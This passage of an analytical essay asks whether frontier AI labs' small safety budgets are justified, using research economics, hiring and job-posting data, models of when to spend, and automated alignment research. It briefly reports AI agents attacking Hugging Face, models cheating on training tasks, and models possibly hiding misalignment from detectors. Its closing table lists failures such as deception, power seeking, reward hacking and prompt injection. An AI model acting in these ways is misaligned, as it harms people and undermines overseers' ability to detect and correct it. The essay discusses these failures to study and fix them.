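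Other economists dispute the explanation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from economic growth. The average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by 50% since 1977, although the data are noisy enough that there may have been no change. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. If Fort and colleagues are right, firms still find ideas as easily as before, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth.

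This dispute is of limited relevance to alignment. Both sides study established industries, where easy discoveries may be long gone, while alignment is young and might still have plenty left. Both sides can also measure output by counting transistors, tonnes of wheat or patents, but alignment has no comparable measure. The test for breakthrough patents wouldn't provide one, because it identifies patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Where researchers can't recognise progress, a paper could pass that test just because later papers followed its lead, even if it didn't advance the field.

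The chip industry's response to falling research productivity is also relevant to AI safety, and it weakens the case for small budgets. As each researcher achieved less, chipmakers hired 18 times as many, because denser chips were worth the cost. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 study, recommends very large AI safety budgets and evidently sees no contradiction between them and falling research productivity.

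Duplication is a more immediate worry for a lab thinking of doubling its safety team. Economists call it "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time can end up pursuing the same ideas. Suppose ten researchers each pick one of ten promising ideas at random. On average they will try about 6.5 of the ideas. Another ten researchers would bring the total to 8.8, adding only 2.3. With 100 promising ideas, the first ten researchers would cover 9.6 and the second ten another 8.6, so very little work would be duplicated.

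Duplication is therefore a serious problem only if ideas are few or coordination is poor. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links on the field's work, which suggests that researchers aren't short of things to try. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the topics, so we can't tell from the review how many of these efforts are promising. Poor coordination is easier to fix than a shortage of ideas, for example by assigning researchers to different approaches. Some duplication is also useful because results in this field are hard to judge, and an answer is more trustworthy when a second team reaches it independently.

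### Many bets and big prizes

If nobody can predict which approaches will work, funders can support many different ones and see which do. Several commenters on *How to turn money into AI safety?* favoured this. One proposed having researchers work in different directions without a standard curriculum or supervisor, since these would push everyone towards the same way of thinking. A tournament would then test their proposals, with one player defending each proposal, another attacking it and a judge choosing between the two players.

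The commenter who had said that researchers don't know how to divide up the problem agreed that small, varied bets make sense, but only up to a point. He argued that large sums encourage people to impress funders, and that without a sound measure of progress the field would fill up with people who are good at that. Another commenter replied that scarcity can do the same damage, because applicants who keep getting rejected learn to propose what they think funders want. Both effects seem real. The first commenter, though sceptical of large sums, also thought there was "probably" room to fund more small bets at the spending levels of the time. The defence of the labs requires returns to have already diminished at current budgets, so even his view doesn't go far enough to support it. Spending has grown since then, and his answer might be different now.

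In item 40, Yudkowsky says he would have more hope, though not much, in credibly promising to pay a lot of money afterwards to anyone who produces good work. Funders would then only have to judge the results, which is usually easier than predicting who will succeed.

A prize is also cheap if nobody wins it, so a leader who thinks the field has no good ideas could promise $10 billion for a solution and expect to keep the money. A lack of ideas therefore can't explain why a frightened leader wouldn't offer one. He might still hold back if good judges were scarce, because a method that looks impressive but doesn't work could win, and a lab might then rely on it to control a dangerous system.

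Prizes also have more ordinary problems. Researchers need salaries and compute before they have results, so many could compete only with a backer. They also have to believe the money will come. In a comment on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, one researcher wrote that everyone wants courses and textbooks for the field, but that grants and jobs go to people with research results. He compared himself to a driver who rescues a stranded hitchhiker on the promise of payment in town, knowing the hitchhiker will have no reason to pay once they arrive. A well-funded prize with clear rules could solve that problem for textbooks, which are much easier to judge than solutions to alignment.

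### Experiments with checkable answers

Some alignment research produces results that people can already check. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives examples such as catching models that cheat on their training tasks, reviewing transcripts to see whether models describe their actions accurately, and drawing out behaviour that researchers worry about. A researcher can plant known cases of cheating and count how many a new detector finds. Funders can then see which detector works better without having to foresee the whole solution to alignment.

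Alignment research has sometimes been short of money rather than ideas. An academic safety researcher, also commenting on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, said that their lab had no large computing cluster or research engineers, and that projects from over a year earlier still had no one to carry them out. This was one university lab several years ago, but a frontier lab has plenty of the computing power and engineers it lacked.

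The main objection is that such experiments may be easy to check because they avoid the hard part. Yudkowsky expects many problems of superintelligence, including AI that behaves well to fool its makers, to stay hidden in weaker systems. Some of the DeepMind researchers answered that scientists can create similar problems in weaker models and study them safely, though one thought that many would still appear only later. A commenter on the 2026 reassessment worried that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that this inability is becoming less certain as the models improve.

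A good score on today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it is much better evidence about the next model, and a lab that plans to release that model needs such evidence.

### What alignment researchers say they lack

David Africa, an alignment researcher, comes closer than most of his empirically minded colleagues to the view that ideas limit alignment research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) writes that technical execution is no longer the main bottleneck, because AI is rapidly automating it. He says the scarce skills are turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks AI can help brainstorm those questions but can't yet judge whether they capture the right worry, and he doesn't expect that to change within 18 months.

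His advice to stop funding implementation capacity partly supports a leader who won't hire more engineers. But he also expects the value of senior researchers with good taste to rise sharply as execution gets cheaper. On his account, a lab should move money towards those people and towards choosing research questions, which doesn't justify a small total budget.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the process has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. That sounds more like a shortage of time to test ideas and fit them together than a shortage of ideas. Shah doesn't think catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome, but he considers it plausible enough to justify "a significant amount of effort".

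Two researchers can't speak for the whole field, but their accounts suggest that what limits research varies with the work, and that one team in a lab could lack good questions while another lacks engineering time.

### Can lab leaders borrow Yudkowsky's premise?

Most frontier labs take an empirical approach to safety. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describes their plan as improving models in small steps, applying the best available safety methods at each step, and using the new models to improve those methods. This plan works only if someone can tell whether the methods worked on the last model. A leader who says the field can't recognise progress has a reason not to fund more research, but that claim also removes his reason for thinking the next release is safe.

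The premise also fits badly with the odds that leaders give. Yudkowsky thinks everyone's death is close to certain on the current path, so he can consistently expect little from another billion dollars. But Amodei thinks the risk is very low on the right path. That implies either that alignment will turn out fairly easy, in which case good ideas can't be all that scarce, or that research can make enough progress in time.

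A leader can take the danger seriously without accepting Yudkowsky's view of the research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, but he rejects much of the rest of Yudkowsky's list. The 2026 reassessment credits him with predicting that AI would become useful for tasks such as interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, before it became dangerous by default. Christiano's view is a more natural one for the head of an empirical lab than Yudkowsky's, but it gives that leader more worthwhile research to fund.

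A lab leader could consistently keep part of Yudkowsky's argument by saying that the lab already funds all the checkable experiments worth doing, and that nobody can judge the more speculative work well enough to justify paying for it. This would explain a small budget without undermining the lab's safety plan. The claim would be false at any lab where good, checkable experiments are delayed by a lack of staff or compute.

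## Researchers as the limit, and what hiring records show

A lab with good experiments waiting to be run can advertise for people to run them, and if nobody suitable applies, it can offer more money. Premise 4 holds only if the higher offer also fails to attract suitable people.

### What extra money buys when researchers are scarce

Economists measure how hiring responds to pay with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, a bigger budget pays the same people more for the same work. In a field that spends its whole budget on salaries, doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by

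`2^(η/(1 + η))`

where η is the elasticity. If η is 0.5, the field gets 26% more researchers and pays each of them 59% more. If η is 2, it gets 59% more researchers and pays them 26% more.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared US federal research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in a national survey. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists rose little when pay rose, so a significant part of each increase in federal spending went to higher wages. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence, gained the most. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. Private firms had to pay the higher wages too, so public money displaced some private research.

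That gives premise 4 real but limited support. If an estimate is 50% too high, two-thirds of the estimated effect remains. Goolsbee also studied entire professions, which grow slowly because a physicist takes many years to train. Alignment research is tiny compared with the professions it recruits from. A few hundred more people would double it, and an experienced machine-learning engineer already has many of the necessary skills. Frontier labs also spend enormous sums on compute, which doesn't raise safety researchers' salaries.

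A single lab has more ways to add safety researchers than the field as a whole. Even in a year when the number of trained alignment researchers is fixed, it can hire from universities and rivals or move people over from its own capability teams. Hiring from another safety team might do the world little good, but moving a capability researcher increases the total number of people working on safety.

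Raising pay to attract researchers does cost more than the new hires' salaries. Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers at $500,000 each and must offer $600,000 to attract ten more. If it raises everyone else's pay to match, its wage bill goes from $50 million to $66 million, so each new researcher costs $1.6 million. A manager with an ordinary budget might well refuse. But if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, each new researcher would only have to cut its probability by 0.00016 percentage points to justify that cost.

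### Many beginners, few mentors

A rough count from September 2025 put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them in technical research. Technical staff had been growing by about a fifth a year, fast enough to double in a little under four years. The count includes estimates of the size of some lab teams based on their research agendas and publications, so it could easily miss people there, especially those who work on safety part-time.

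The supply of beginners is growing much faster than that. In April 2026, AI safety research fellowships expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates that year, around twice as many people as the whole field had employed the previous September. Some people complete more than one fellowship and others leave for different work, so the number of newcomers is lower. Still, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and even at 3%, a programme with 50 places turns away more than 1,600 applications.

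Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. Too few applicants may be good enough, but programmes may also be rejecting good ones, because staff have little time to read each of several thousand applications and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well.

MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. It reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Its graduates probably do better than most because it can be selective, but the figures suggest that a few months' training can turn capable outsiders into employable researchers.

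New researchers who are good enough to hire may still need someone to help them choose a question, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide when to give up. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have too few experienced people to do this. So they look for recruits who can work without much supervision, and reject others who might have become good with help.

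AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found the same preference in job adverts. Of 69 openings at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026, 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Eleven adverts stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years. These figures support Teichman's account but don't establish it, because the sample is small and titles such as "chief of staff" have nothing to do with mentoring.

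A shortage of mentors can hold back growth for years. Suppose a field has 100 people who can lead research. If each trains three juniors over two years, and one in three of those juniors becomes a leader, the field has 200 leaders after two years and 400 after four. If each can train only one junior, it has 133 after two years and 178 after four. Funders can't shorten the two years of training, but they can pay for staff to take over leaders' administration and routine engineering, so that each leader has time to train more juniors.

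Research managers are especially scarce, even though a good one doesn't have to be a brilliant researcher. That should make the shortage easier to relieve, because a lab could hire managers from other sciences and teach them about alignment. They would need time to learn the field, but less than someone who also had to learn to run a research team.

Anthropic's hiring has moved away from junior staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to a summary of the study in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. About a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

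These figures cover the whole company, so safety teams may differ. If they follow the same pattern, the lab is saving mentors' time today but will have fewer experienced researchers in a few years. That should at least worry a leader who says that senior people are the limit. The tradeoff makes sense only if AI will soon replace much of the work those future researchers would have done.

### What a hiring record can reveal

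Hiring records could help show whether a lab can't find researchers or doesn't much want them, but most records have more than one plausible explanation.

| Record | Most natural reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs stay open for months at high pay | Suitable researchers are scarce | The lab is too picky, or leaves one advert up permanently |
| Managers freeze hiring or cap the safety team's size | Money is short or safety has low priority | The team has too few people to supervise newcomers |
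| The lab rejects applicants who could do the work | Money is short or safety has low priority | The lab has too few mentors |
| The lab quickly moves its own staff into safety | Researchers were available all along | The work didn't require alignment specialists |

The defence of low budgets would be strongest for a lab that advertised many safety jobs, offered exceptional pay, trained beginners and still couldn't fill its vacancies. A lab that turned away good candidates while its senior researchers had time to supervise them would fit the critics' account much better.

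Rejected applicants certainly exist. In 2023 the founder of a new safety organisation guessed that the field had twice as many people who could contribute within a month as it had jobs, and twenty times as many who could contribute within half a year if they had decent mentoring. The founder had no formal method and wanted to persuade people to start more organisations, and the field has grown since. But on this estimate, most of the unused talent needed a mentor before it could be useful.

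### The jobs that labs advertise

Frontier labs mostly advertise for work other than research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, classified the roles open in early March 2026. Research accounted for only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31% at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%.

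OpenAI had roughly 700 openings by their figures, since the 21 for its chip project made up 3% of the total. About 50 of the 700 were in research of any kind, and nearly 200 were in sales.

Denain and Hutcheson don't give a separate share for safety. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of both companies' job postings. Someone could in principle use the archive to calculate that share, but they would have to decide which jobs count as safety jobs.

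The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has listed 39 safety, policy and security openings at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. If OpenAI's total was about 700 at the time, those 28 jobs were 4% of it, close to the share of safety staff in Olson's headcount. But the listing is undated and isn't limited to alignment. In an analysis of the same job board, nearly half of the positions at AI labs required information-security skills.

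*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an unsigned website that sorts job adverts by category, separates alignment from more ordinary safety work. In May 2026 it counted 18 openings at Anthropic in "Safety & Alignment" and 48 in "Trust & Safety", which usually covers work against fraud, abuse and other misuse of a company's products. At OpenAI it counted 195 openings in sales, which it puts at 29% of the total, and 58 in trust and safety, which would be about 9%. Combining the two safety categories could more than triple the apparent demand for alignment researchers at Anthropic.

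A lab may be interested in hiring safety researchers even if only a small share of its job adverts are for them. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advert for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none. A company can also hire more researchers every year while their share of openings falls, if its sales force grows faster. 80,000 Hours writes in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) that employers often say they would love to hire people with many years of experience, but may not advertise those jobs publicly.

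Over the previous year, according to the same article, safety-relevant postings had fallen at OpenAI and risen at Google DeepMind. The two companies recruit from much the same pool, so a shortage across the field can't easily explain why their postings moved in opposite directions. Different priorities could explain it, as could a change in how either company recruits.

Vacancies in the field don't usually stay open very long either. Among 500 AI jobs that opened and later closed on the career pages of 94 companies, the median advert for alignment or interpretability work stayed up for 41 days. For red-teaming and safeguards, which involve attacking models to find weaknesses and blocking misuse, the median was 52 days. Jobs in post-training and reinforcement learning, the later stages of building a model, closed after a median of 19 days.

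Alignment jobs seem harder to fill than some jobs on the capability side, but six weeks is far too short a wait to indicate a shortage that no salary can end. These figures leave out jobs that were still open, so they understate the typical wait. A company may also take down an advert because it gave up on filling the job.

### Freezes, closures and transfers

The best-documented hiring freeze at a government AI safety body was not caused by a lack of suitable researchers. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze the hiring of federal civilian staff, with some exceptions. The order covered the Commerce Department, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies alignment, tried to grow quickly but had decided by 2023 to shrink. That decision doesn't show whether good applicants were available.

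Frontier labs don't have to announce a freeze or a cap on a safety team. Job adverts don't rule one out, because a team at its cap still needs to replace people who leave. Reorganisations are easier to see from outside, and OpenAI has had several.

In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", and the others moved to different jobs. OpenAI described the team's work as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission, so closing it probably took little away from technical alignment research.

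The changes that summer affected people closer to the technical work. Citing an article in Wired, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put its safety teams under the same vice-president as research in July, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Heidecke's work had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

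In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but the dispute is mostly about whether the current arrangement still counts as a team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), in both accounts senior staff in existing teams handle biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

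None of these changes is a hiring freeze, and moving safety researchers closer to the people who train models could make their work more useful. But experienced leaders are said to be the field's scarcest resource, and a lab that believes this should be especially careful not to lose them, or to divide their work so that no one is responsible for the whole risk.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. They told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. A company might dismiss even a hard-to-replace employee for that, so the case supports the critics only if the employees' account is right.

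The most direct evidence on the supply of researchers is OpenAI's response after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work. No other major research area at the company had a larger absolute increase, and growth sped up significantly after the attack.

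In July, OpenAI began to want alignment researchers more urgently and found more within weeks, although the world's supply hadn't suddenly grown. Priorities therefore explain at least some of the earlier limit. The company measured the rise itself, and better record-keeping could account for part of it. The transferred researchers may also have achieved less than the existing team, which would be consistent with diminishing returns. Even so, a 77% increase in eight months is hard to reconcile with a fixed supply of labour.

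OpenAI seems to have moved people even more abruptly in security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its infrastructure security. Production engineers can probably learn security work more easily than alignment research, so the move shows more about management's freedom to act than about the supply of alignment talent.

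### How labs compete for capability researchers

Leading capability researchers are scarce too, and AI companies have responded by offering them very large pay packages. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed that description and said that offers that large went to only a few people in senior roles. Later that summer the New York Times reported that Meta had doubled its offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, to about $250 million over four years.

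Advertised salaries for safety work are high by ordinary standards. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes AI labs as looking to strengthen their safety teams, and cites an OpenAI opening for a researcher on biological and chemical risks with base pay of $295,000 to $445,000. That figure leaves out shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company. It is also the pay for an advertised job, while Meta's offer to Deitke went to one person it badly wanted. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that labs pay safety staff less for comparable work.

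Deitke's reported package, which works out at $62.5 million a year, gives an idea of what companies can afford when they think a few people matter. The same money would pay 140 people at the top of OpenAI's advertised range, equal to almost a quarter of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. A lab might not find 140 good people at that salary, but it could offer some of the best alignment researchers several million dollars each and see whether any accepted.

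Competition for capability researchers is an imperfect guide to what would happen in safety. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, a rival loses one, so the hire can be worth a great deal to Meta even if the total amount of research stays the same. A leader who only wants somebody to solve alignment gains much less by hiring from another safety team. If very high pay only moved researchers between teams, a sincere leader could reasonably refuse to offer it.

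But pay can also bring people into safety from elsewhere. It could persuade capability researchers to switch, or keep a physicist from going into finance. Several years of high salaries would also influence what students chose to study. A leader who objects to bidding wars between safety teams could reserve the largest offers for people who don't yet work in the field.

Some researchers would refuse a job because they dislike the company or doubt that it will act on their findings. Higher pay might not change their minds, but the shortage would then depend partly on how the leader acts. Promising researchers the freedom to publish, or a say over whether to release a model, might attract people whom a higher salary would not.

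### Rejecting most applicants during a shortage

A high rejection rate doesn't by itself disprove a talent constraint. If a few alignment researchers produce most of the valuable results, a lab can receive far more applications than it can read and still be short of the people it needs.

The strength of this reply depends on whether labs can identify those few people in advance. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom five would be outstanding and the rest would contribute nothing. A lab that selects carefully accepts three of the outstanding applicants and ten of the others. The 87 it rejects include two outstanding applicants. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, hiring all 87 would cost $87 million a year and add only two useful people.

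Most employers would be right not to hire a large group of researchers to find two outstanding ones, but a lab leader trying to prevent a $1 trillion loss might reach the opposite conclusion. If a year's work by an outstanding researcher cut the odds of that loss by 0.005 percentage points, it would be worth $50 million, and two such researchers would justify hiring all the others. The more valuable the best researchers are, the more an employer loses by rejecting one by mistake, so if a few people matter enormously, that can be a reason to hire more widely.

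The main obstacle to hiring all 87 might be supervision. Eighty-five unproductive colleagues would take up the time of people already doing good work, which could easily cancel the gain from the other two. A lab could give all 87 a three-month trial and keep only those who did well. The trial would cost about $22 million in pay and related expenses, and if each mentor could supervise three people, it would also occupy 29 experienced researchers. Few safety teams could spare that many, but a frontier lab could borrow some from its capability teams.

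## Strong models as the limit, and as a new source of research labour

A lab with plenty of good researchers could still lack models strong enough for their work. Dario Amodei made this argument in 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models.

### Why a method may have to wait for a better model

Amodei's example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. The hope is that people can judge an argument about a question they couldn't answer themselves. Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote papers about debate in 2018, expecting it to work where ordinary human feedback would fail. When researchers tried it, weak models limited what they could do. A person can judge a debate only if both sides make sense, and Amodei thought this required frontier models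 or, on some topics, even stronger ones.

He told Patel that inventing a method is easy and "a very small fraction of what needs to be done". He thought most of the learning comes from trying the method on a capable system and seeing what goes wrong. The best counterexample he could think of was interpretability, where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But he said that even there, OpenAI had recently used a very powerful model to help explain weaker ones.

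Amodei was explaining why Anthropic should stay at the frontier, and nothing in his argument supports a small safety budget. If better models make safety research more productive, each new model is a reason to do more of it. His view is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ideas are scarce, because if he finds methods easy to invent, he should have many to test.

### The case for waiting

The argument can still support a low budget today, because a dollar may buy more safety in a few years than it does now if stronger models make research more productive.

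Suppose a leader has a fixed sum B, spends x of it now and saves the rest. At each stage, research output grows with spending raised to the power η, which is below 1, so returns diminish. The same money achieves m times as much later. Total research is then

`x^η + m(B − x)^η`

and the best share to spend now is

`x/B = 1/(1 + m^(1/(1 − η)))`

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that η is about 0.3 for safety research, which means that doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research. With that value, a leader who expects research to become twice as productive should spend 27% of the money now, and one who expects it to become ten times as productive should spend less than 4%. Even a 50% chance of having no time to use the savings raises that second share only to 9%, because it reduces the expected gain from tenfold to fivefold.

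So a sincere leader could spend little now and a great deal later, but this calculation assumes that the two stages are equally long. If "now" lasts five years and "later" lasts six months, the saved money has to be spent ten times as fast, and returns diminish much more steeply. With η at 0.3, a sum spread evenly over five years buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in six months. Strong models would have to make research more than five times as productive just to make up for the shorter time. If they made it ten times as productive, the best share to spend before they arrived would be 27%, or half if there were a 50% chance that the later stage never came.

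Many people expect the later stage to be short. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI able to do science in general might arrive only after rapid progress has used up much of the time that alignment research needed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of the labs' own plans by the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the labs expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

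A leading lab could try to lengthen the later stage by pausing. Bostrom (2026) models the timing of superintelligence and finds that, for many settings, the best strategy is to reach it quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A lab that plans to do most of its safety research at the end therefore needs a credible way to pause at that point, which is hard while rivals are close behind.

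### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer built their model for donors. In it, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and the unspent money grows. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so early work achieves little, work done once the field is fairly well prepared achieves a lot, and returns eventually fade.

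The funder's best spending rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe. With even odds of AGI by 2030, the funder should spend roughly 25–35% of its capital each year during the 2020s. With even odds by 2040, the range is about 8–18%, and by 2050 it is roughly 5–15%. By the paper's estimate, donors were spending at most 3% a year.

A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come soon, but for more saving if AGI is probably decades away, because the funder may then need a larger sum to reach the steep part of the curve. Most heads of frontier labs expect powerful AI within a few years, so they can't cite the problem's difficulty as a reason to save.

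The case for waiting depends on better AI making safety researchers more productive. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves this effect out because it treats AI capabilities and safety research as independent. They acknowledge the omission and expect it to matter little. For anyone who disagrees, they point to the model's "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AGI is coming within a fixed time. Returns to research can be set high for that period.

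They set the exponent on research spending very low for that period, at 0.05, because they assume that a half-year alarm would bring panic, that useful work might be possible only inside secure labs, and that people who expect AGI within months may care less about money. With that exponent, doubling spending during the alarm would produce only 3.5% more research, and multiplying it by ten would produce 12% more. Adding the alarm to the model nevertheless raises the best rate of spending beforehand. One likely reason is that they also assume research in the final months builds on earlier results, so a field that enters those months with twice as much research behind it gets 23% more done in them.

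These results depend on about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When he drew most of the inputs at random instead of fixing them, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, still above what donors were spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is expected soon. Its author says outright that the model isn't correct. The gap between 5% and 35% shows that such models can settle little.

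Cook and Corlouer's second model comes closer to supporting delay. In it, the funder has a growing stock of assets such as skilled people, knowledge and trust, and can use them up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use no more than about 3% of the stock each year. The heaviest use comes after the single most likely date for AGI, which one commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found so counterintuitive that they wondered if it refuted the model. Even if the result is right, "waiting" in this model means building up researchers and knowledge for later, so a lab following it would be training a lot of people.

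Some other work also has to start early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time. Debate is an example from inside a lab. Its inventors couldn't test it properly in 2018, but coming up with it early took few resources and gave later researchers something to try.

### What a lab does with the money it doesn't spend

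A donor who waits keeps the money in principle, but can lose it before spending it. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as available to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published.

A lab that delays safety research doesn't normally save anything for later. It can't store this year's chip-hours, so capability teams or customers use them instead. If capability research gets them, stronger models arrive sooner, and the lab has less time to prepare. Donors in Cook and Corlouer's model can't change the date of AGI, but a frontier lab can. The lab's growing revenue may let it spend far more on safety later, but it will do so only if its managers choose safety over everything else they could buy.

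A leader who is sincerely waiting for better models should therefore be able to name the capability that would make the research worthwhile. They could also promise a budget for when a model reaches it, and hire in advance the people who would direct the work. If they do none of this, outsiders can't tell whether they are waiting for better models or don't want to spend.

A leader who held back safety spending in 2023 because Claude 2 was too weak to study should have increased it sharply as models improved. If safety still takes only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in 2026, either the company thinks the models it needs for safety research are still to come or something else is keeping the share down.

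### Outsiders lack models more than labs do

Limited access is a much better explanation for low output outside the labs. A university team may be able to send questions to a released model, but it usually can't retrain the model or look inside it. It may not be able to use the newest systems, because labs run their strongest agents internally, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Cook and Corlouer expect this gap to matter most at the end, when perhaps only a few researchers inside a lab will have the information and tools for useful work. An outside donor's money would then buy little, but the lab could still use its own models for research, so lack of access can't explain the lab's own low safety budget.

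Even outsiders may need frontier models less than Amodei suggested in 2023. Anthropic's most ambitious experiment in automated alignment research ran mostly on small models that anyone can download.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the 2023 interview, Amodei said that AI might "maybe someday" do alignment research itself. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* was examining whether models could speed up alignment research as much as they speed up other AI work. Anthropic reported that agents in the project outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

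In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten common ways models misbehave.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
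| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
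| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for a fix. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and tried it on a small open model with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could read one another's results and copy what worked. They weren't allowed to use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

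The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. On each, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

`closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)`

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

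On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations too, where another AI invented new scenarios to provoke it.

The methods passed the capability check, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. They passed because the samples were so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably count as damage. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't prove that capability is unchanged.

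### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested.

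The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

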